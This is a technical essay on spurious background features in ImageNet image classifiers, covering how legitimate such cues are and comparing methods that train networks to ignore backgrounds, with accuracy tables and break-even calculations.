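A standard ImageNet classifier has to divide all its confidence among 1,000 classes, none of which is correct for a photo of an empty hummingbird feeder. "Hummingbird" is probably the best available answer, because every training image that showed a hummingbird feeder had that label.

Suppose that out of 1,000 photographs of feeders, 100 show a hummingbird, 25 show an animal from another ImageNet class and 875 show neither. A classifier that can detect only the feeder should give "hummingbird" a probability of 10% if it can answer "none of these". If it has to treat one of the ImageNet classes as present, the same evidence makes the correct probability 100/125, or 80%.

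Classifiers sometimes give a feature more weight than the object itself, even when the object's correct class is available. Forced choice does not excuse these errors. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of bees on a feeder that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird", although "bee" is an ImageNet class. In another case, a grasshopper among leaves was labelled "koala". Jets of water cause similar errors. They appear more often with fireboats than with fountains in the training images, and networks label many fountains "fireboat".

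Answering "hummingbird" for an empty feeder can also do harm, for example when a garden camera uses the classifier to count hummingbirds and records visits that never happened. The camera's owner could avoid this by ignoring low-confidence answers, but only if the classifier is less confident about empty feeders than about real birds. Neuhaus and colleagues' score measures this difference in confidence, so forced choice does not fully excuse a low score.

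Results from networks trained on 21,000 classes help separate the two explanations. The larger set has classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so these networks can label some of the features correctly. Training on it raised ViT-B's score by 0.081 and ConvNeXt-L's by 0.140, compared with training on 1,000 classes alone. After further training on the original 1,000 classes, the networks could no longer output "bird feeder", but they kept about four-fifths of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the networks had learned about the images, not from the additional output classes. The larger training set may also have helped in other ways, for instance by including more pictures of hummingbirds.

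### The share that is legitimate

None of these ImageNet counts measures how many features called spurious are legitimate cues. The closest attempt is an error analysis by Singla and colleagues, who accept that spurious features can be useful. In one of their examples, most of a matchstick is outside the picture, and the network recognises it from the flame.

One study examined 324 classes with at least one core and one spurious feature. For each class, it compared the images that a network had wrongly assigned to the class with those it had assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 classes, the wrongly assigned images had weaker spurious features and stronger core features, so the spurious features helped to distinguish correct assignments from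 wrong ones. The other 223 classes fitted neither pattern.

The figure of 17 of 101, or 17%, counts classes, so it is not the share of spurious features that are legitimate. The comparison also makes spurious features look worse than they are. A picture without a fireboat seldom has strong fireboat features, so a network will usually label it "fireboat" only if something else raises the score. Even an ideal classifier's few errors would tend to follow this pattern. The analysis also leaves out pictures that the network would have misclassified without the spurious feature.

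The other counts don't narrow the range either. The 630 features lie outside the object, but anywhere from none to all of them could be legitimate. The 322 harmful features can mislead a classifier when the object is absent, but such a feature may still be a legitimate cue, as when a feeder helps to identify a blurred hummingbird. Figures such as the 3% of ImageNet-9 images in which the background fooled a network, or the shares of CLIP's errors attributed to backgrounds, are proportions of images or errors, not of features.

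A direct measurement would need to test each feature in three ways.

**Added value.** Train one classifier on the object alone and another on the object plus the feature. With Y as the label, F as the foreground and S as the spurious feature, the average gain in bits is

gain = average of [log₂ p(Y|F,S) − log₂ p(Y|F)]

where p is the probability that each classifier gives the correct label. If both classifiers are as good as possible, the gain equals I(Y;S|F), the feature's added value. A second classifier can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the feature, so a control should receive the feature from a randomly chosen photograph.

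A stability test repeats the measurement with the same two classifiers, unchanged, on independently collected photographs. Some of these should come from searches for the feature instead of the class, so that they include feeders without hummingbirds. Both classifiers need a "none of these" answer for such pictures.

A cue can stop being useful when it is right too rarely for the weight a classifier gives it. Suppose a blurred bird has a 50% chance of being a hummingbird, and a feeder in the background raises the classifier's estimate to 80%. If the bird is a hummingbird, the classifier gains log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68 bits. If not, the probability it assigns to the correct answer falls from 50% to 20%, a loss of 1.32 bits. At this weight, the feeder helps on average only if more than about 66% of blurred birds seen with feeders are hummingbirds. Below that, it could still help a classifier that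 gave it less weight, so a cue with a negative gain should be tested again with readjusted weights.

The **override rate** is the share of test photographs that the classifier assigns to the feature's usual class. The test uses natural photographs in which the feature appears with an object from a different class, such as bees on feeders, and people can identify the object from a crop. Similar photographs without the feature would show how often the classifier makes the same error for other reasons.

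The results would sort features as follows.

| Added value in ImageNet | Added value in new collections | Overrides clear objects | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Rarely | Legitimate cue |
| Yes | Yes | Often | Useful cue with too much weight |
| Yes | No | Rarely or often | Product of sampling |
| No | No | Rarely | Redundant |
| No | No | Often | Harmful without any benefit |

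A random sample of 100 of the 630 features would be enough to estimate the legitimate share to within about ten percentage points, apart from errors in the three tests. The researchers would still have to decide whether to count each feature once or weight it by how many photographs it appears in. The two methods could give quite different answers, because a feeder in 15% of a class's images affects far more predictions than a cue in 1% of them.

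## What training classifiers to ignore backgrounds gains and costs

A network cannot learn to associate grass with cows if the cows in its training pictures appear on grass no more often than other objects do. Most methods for suppressing backgrounds create this condition by cutting objects out and pasting them into other scenes. These composites look less natural than photographs, which can lower accuracy, but they also add variety to the training pictures, which can raise it. A fair test has to separate both effects from the effect of ignoring the background.

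### Training on random backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9 and tested each model on all the other versions, including one in which every image's background comes from the next class in the list.

| Trained on | Unedited photographs | Own-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Background alone (tiled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
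| Unedited photographs | 85.95% | 73.80% | 53.58% | 48.77% | 40.54% |
| Own-class backgrounds | 75.01% | 74.40% | 51.36% | 45.41% | 41.58% |
| Random backgrounds | 73.23% | 71.33% | 71.53% | 71.09% | 14.62% |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.32% | 48.49% | 53.28% | 78.07% | 8.22% |

Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images from 53.58% to 71.53% and removed the BG-gap. The network did little better than guessing when shown only backgrounds. But its accuracy on unedited photographs was 73.23%, compared with 85.95% for a network trained normally.

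Only about 1.8 of those 12.7 points can be attributed to losing the link between class and background. The network trained on own-class backgrounds also learned from composites, but its backgrounds still indicated the class. Even with that link intact, it scored only 75.01% on unedited photographs, a loss of 10.9 points. On own-class composites, the two networks differ by 3.1 points (74.40% against 71.33%).

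Xiao and colleagues report these scores but do not make this calculation. Neither network trained on objects in their original scenes, so some of the 10.9 points may be a real loss from suppressing backgrounds. The rest probably comes from the crude pasting. The 1.8-point difference is also imprecise. With 4,050 test images, sampling error alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to nearly four points.

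Training a classifier to ignore backgrounds could lose more accuracy than the own-class network suggests. Once a network has learned the shift, a next-class background identifies the label as well as an own-class background does. Yet the next-class network scored 78.07% on its own kind of composite, 6.5 points more than the random-background network scored on random ones, and this lead is larger than the own-class network's. Either the own-class network made poor use of its backgrounds, or objects such as fish are easier to see against another class's scenery, such as a lawn.

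The same network learned to treat backgrounds as evidence for the preceding class instead of ignoring them, which is why it scored below chance on backgrounds alone and only 52.32% on unedited photographs. To learn to ignore backgrounds, a classifier needs training images whose backgrounds are unrelated to the label, and backgrounds that are always wrong are still related to it.

### How a background can predict well and add little

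A network trained on tiled backgrounds classified half of them correctly. One trained on objects against black scored 84.20% on such images, while one trained on whole photographs scored 85.95% on whole photographs. Adding the background to the object apparently raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, even though the background is highly predictive by itself.

Most of the background's information is evidently redundant with the object's. Suppose the object settles the class in nine photographs out of ten and leaves two equally likely classes in the tenth. The average uncertainty after seeing the object is then 0.1 bits, so the background can add at most 0.1 bits, even though it might provide a full bit to someone who cannot see the object. It can raise accuracy by at most five percentage points, because guessing between the two remaining classes is already right half the time.

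The gap of less than two points is a rough estimate of how much the background adds, and it may be too low. The object-only score may be inflated, because GrabCut's outline is itself a clue to the class and the black area around the object contains no clutter. The network trained on whole photographs may also have combined object and background badly.

Because backgrounds are redundant, a network could in principle ignore them with little loss of accuracy, but it still has to learn to do so. The network trained on objects against black scored only 54.62% on unedited photographs and 35.88% on random backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the objects, but with no scenery in its training images, it had never had to pick them out of a scene. Removing backgrounds from training images therefore works much worse than randomising them.

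### Learning without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on photographs that have no labels. In one common form, the network sees two altered views of each photograph and learns to give them similar outputs. It can often do this by matching the lawn in one view to the lawn in the other, without recognising the dog. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, tried three ways to prevent this:

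- **Removal** replaces the background with plain grey of random brightness.
- **Random replacement** uses a tiled background from another photograph.
- **Swapping** adds a decoy to random replacement. The decoy has the same background as the first view but different contents where the object was, and the network has to learn to tell the two apart.

Ryali and colleagues used a program trained without human labels to locate the objects. The background alterations worked best when they affected only a minority of the views, usually 10% to 30%. To measure the result, the researchers froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using ordinary labelled ImageNet photographs.

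| Training method | Background change | ImageNet accuracy before | After | BG-gap before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | Swapping | 67.7% | 69.5% | 11.1 | 3.8 |
| BYOL | Random replacement | 72.7% | 73.9% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| SwAV | Removal | 72.2% | 73.6% | 10.9 | 9.0 |

Ordinary accuracy rose in all three cases, and a gain of about one point remained after much longer training. With labels for only 1% of the images, the gain for MoCo-v2 grew to 4.0 points.

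Extra variety is unlikely to explain most of the gain. When Ryali and colleagues greyed the background in only one of the two views, MoCo-v2 gained 0.1 points. Replacing the background with a random one gained 0.6 points when done in one view and 1.4 when done in both, and adding the decoy brought the total to 2.0. These tests used a better program for locating objects. The decoy directly penalises matching by background, so its contribution is the best evidence that the network had been using this shortcut. The 0.6 points from altering one view could still come from variety.

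Changing backgrounds did not help in ordinary training with labels, which provides another check because extra variety should help there too. A ResNet-50 scored 76.4% without background changes and between 76.4% and 76.6% when they affected up to 30% of the images. Tripling the length of training made no difference. When the changes affected half of the images, accuracy fell to about 76%.

The network's features changed more than that small loss suggests. Ryali and colleagues froze the network that had trained with half of its backgrounds replaced at random, then retrained only its final layer on ordinary photographs. It scored 73.5%, so its features had become less suited to such images. Training the whole network further on ordinary photographs restored accuracy to 76.4%. For a labelled ImageNet classifier, mild suppression did not reduce accuracy, and the loss from stronger suppression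 was reversible.

### Recombining objects and scenes

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, separated nearly every ImageNet training photograph into an object and a scene. Their method has five steps:

1. A segmentation program receives the class name and outlines the object. Broader names, such as "horse" for "sorrel", provide alternative outlines.
2. An inpainting program fills the hole that each outline leaves.
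3. Six trained classifiers help to choose among the outlines. They favour a cut-out they can recognise and a leftover scene that no longer suggests the class.
4. During training, the program pastes each object into a scene from any class, at a random position and a new size, and softens the edges.
5. The network also sees unedited photographs, whose share grows as training proceeds.

The method mainly targets vision transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions about position and scale than older designs and must learn more about both from data. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. "Standard augmentation" means routine alterations such as crops and colour changes. Strong augmentation also blends photographs together.

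| Network | Standard augmentation | Without ForAug | With ForAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Basic | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| ViT-S | Moderate | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Moderate | 78.3% | 78.8% |
| ViT-S | Strong | 80.1% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B | Strong | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| ViT-L | Strong | 79.3% | 82.4% |

Accuracy rose by up to six points when the training images had varied little, but held steady for the small and medium transformers already trained with strong augmentation. This suggests that much of the gain comes from adding variety to the training images.

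With moderate augmentation, ViT-S scored 79.1% after ordinary training, 80.7% when trained on objects placed against new backgrounds from their own class, and 81.4% when the backgrounds came from any class. About 1.6 points of the 2.3-point gain therefore came without breaking the link between class and background. The other 0.7 may come from breaking that link or from having many more backgrounds to choose from.

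Nauen and colleagues ran a finer comparison on TinyImageNet, a reduced set of 200 classes. Ordinary training gave ViT-S 68.3% accuracy. Pasting objects back into their own filled-in scenes, at new positions and sizes, raised this to 69.9%. Using scenes from the same class gave 75.5%, and using scenes from any class gave 77.5%. For a smaller transformer, moving from same-class scenes to scenes from any class added only 0.1 points. Matching an object with its own scene, whose effect the ImageNet-9 calculation could not isolate, evidently helped less here than a wider choice of scenes.

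The fifth step is essential on the full ImageNet. ViT-S scored 68.7% without unedited photographs in the mix, about ten points below ordinary training, and 81.2% with them. The ten-point loss is similar to the 10.9 points that the own-class network lost on ImageNet-9, which suggests that much of the own-class network's loss came from training without unedited photographs. On TinyImageNet, however, ViT-S did better with composites alone than with ordinary photographs.

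The strongly augmented ViT-S best isolates the effect of suppressing backgrounds, because its ordinary accuracy did not change. Nauen and colleagues tested it on *Corner Cases* images, which show objects of fixed sizes in filled-in scenes. With large, centred objects, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 58.8% to 62.3%, while accuracy on the original backgrounds barely changed (73.3% to 73.2%). The network had become less dependent on backgrounds, though practice with new object positions and sizes may still account for part of the gain.

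Preparing the objects and scenes took just under 30 hours on a machine with eight processors, about twice as long as training ViT-B. They can be reused, and pasting them together during training slows each step by about 1%.

### When the training set has no exceptions

ImageNet contains some cows on beaches, but a specialised collection may contain none. Roder and Schweighofer designed AutoBackSwap for such collections. An annotator spent a little over four hours marking which patches of 287 Waterbirds images contained the bird. A small network was then trained on these labels to find the birds in the remaining images. It applies two thresholds, a strict one that keeps scenery out of the cut-outs and a lenient one that keeps parts of the bird out of the backgrounds. Another program fills the holes left in the backgrounds, and the classifier trains on birds that have been rotated, resized,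 shifted and placed in new scenes.

Roder and Schweighofer removed every landbird on water and every waterbird on land from the training set, about 5% of the images. An ordinary network then scored 68.4% overall and 33.4% on its worst combination of bird and background. With AutoBackSwap, the scores were 95.1% and 92.2%. The improvement came from variety in the backgrounds specifically. Adding generic variety by blending pictures and changing their colours lowered the ordinary network's score on its worst combination to 15.9%.

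AutoBackSwap helps more when fewer training pictures break the link between breed and background. In the easiest version of Spawrious, a tenth of each breed's training pictures share one background with the other breeds. Accuracy on the worst combination was 89.1% with ordinary training and 88.9% with AutoBackSwap. In the hardest version, where no background is common to all breeds, AutoBackSwap raised it from 51.3% to 64.3%. CLIP scored 79.9% on the hardest version without any training on the dataset, so broad pretraining can help more than swapping backgrounds.

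The main experiments do not measure accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Waterbirds cannot show whether ignoring backgrounds lowers accuracy, because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in its test set, so the background does not help identify the bird.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* moves the suppression to an earlier stage, before the encoder meets the images it will classify. It starts from the observation that the output of an encoder such as CLIP is roughly a sum of two parts:

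output ≈ object part + background part

The researchers paste one object onto K random backgrounds and average the encoder's outputs to get the object's anchor. The object part stays the same, while the background parts average out towards a constant that is shared by all objects and carries no information about the class. The remaining variance from the backgrounds shrinks in proportion to 1/K. The researchers then train a copy of the encoder to produce the anchor for that object on any new background.

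A second copy of the model is a good control for the variety that the composites add. It trains on the same composites for the same time, but learns ordinary class labels instead of anchors. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any combination of bird type and background in Waterbirds, after the researchers trained a linear classifier on images in which every bird appeared on its usual background.

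| Encoder | CLIP | SigLIP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained on the composites with labels | 71.4% | 76.8% |
| Trained on the composites with anchors | 91.8% | 92.7% |

The composites alone account for about 70% of the improvement with CLIP and 78% with SigLIP2. The anchors account for the rest, but their contribution varies widely. Their lead over the control ranged from 4 to 28 points across four sets of starting weights for CLIP. The improvement carries over to natural photographs. On CounterAnimal pictures of bramblings and bulbuls, SigLIP2's worst-group accuracy without a trained classifier rose from 36.3% to 56.7%.

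Training an encoder to ignore backgrounds makes it worse at recognising scenes. That would matter on ImageNet, which has classes such as "lakeside" and "valley", but the main experiments do not report ordinary ImageNet accuracy. In another test, the researchers replaced the anchors with one arbitrary target per class. The encoder still ignored backgrounds on artificial pictures, scoring 90.2% on the worst combination, but it scored as little as 11.7% on real photographs because it had also lost most of its information about objects.

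The sum also describes ordinary ImageNet classifiers less accurately. On a scale where 1 means the parts add up perfectly, SigLIP2 scored about 0.9, CLIP about 0.8 and ImageNet-trained networks about 0.7. Anchors may therefore work less well for the ImageNet-trained networks.

### When suppression pays

Whether to suppress backgrounds depends on how often the classifier will meet unusual ones. Let c be the number of points it loses on usual backgrounds and g the number it gains on random ones. If a share r of future pictures has random backgrounds, suppression raises overall accuracy when

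r > c / (c + g)

The ImageNet-9 scores give these break-even shares for training on random backgrounds:

| Alternative | Usual backgrounds in the test | Loss c | Gain g | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Unedited photographs | 12.7 | 18.0 | 41% |
| Own-class composites | Unedited photographs | 1.8 | 20.2 | 8% |
| Own-class composites | Own-class composites | 3.1 | 20.2 | 13% |

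The first figure applies to someone who would train only on crude composites. It is lower than the two-thirds in the invented example of an ideal classifier, but few uses are likely to involve random backgrounds in four pictures out of ten. The other two figures come closer to reflecting only the harm from breaking the link between background and class. They are a reasonable target for a method that avoids the damage from pasting, but they are as uncertain as the calculation behind them.

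All three assume every error is equally bad. If an error on an unusual background does w times as much harm as any other error, the break-even share becomes c / (c + wg). If w is 10, the 41% falls to about 7%. A wildlife survey that must not miss animals in new habitats could reasonably accept lower accuracy in familiar ones, but an app that sorts holiday photographs probably should not.

Training on more ordinary photographs may help more than training on either kind of composite. The ResNet-50 trained on about four times as many ordinary images beat the random-background network by 23 points on unedited photographs and by 4 on random backgrounds, so it would be more accurate on any mix of the two. However, a network trained on equally many images with random backgrounds might have done better on random backgrounds.

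When a method raises ordinary accuracy, as ForAug does for most of the networks tested, suppressing backgrounds helps whatever share of images have random backgrounds. The strongly augmented ViT-S is the exception, and its results depend on the size of the object. For large, centred objects, it lost 0.1 points on original backgrounds and gained 3.5 on random ones, so suppression breaks even when about 3% of images have random backgrounds. For objects a quarter of the picture's width, it lost 1.6 points and gained about 2.4, which raises the break-even share to 40%. That 40% is only indicative, because the small-object figures vary by more than a point between training runs. A higher share is still to be expected for small objects, because the background can add more information when the object is small.

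The share r should count only pictures whose backgrounds have lost their usual link with the label, and it can be estimated from a sample of pictures from the intended use. A cow in a meadow that the classifier has never seen does not count, because it is still on grass. If 20 out of 200 pictures qualify, the true share is probably between 6% and 14%. That range is narrow enough to rule out training only on crude composites, but too wide to choose between methods whose break-even shares are near 10%. In that range, it is safer to keep unedited photographs in the training mix, or to leave the classifier unchanged and combine predictions from the object and the whole picture at test time, as RCOR does.
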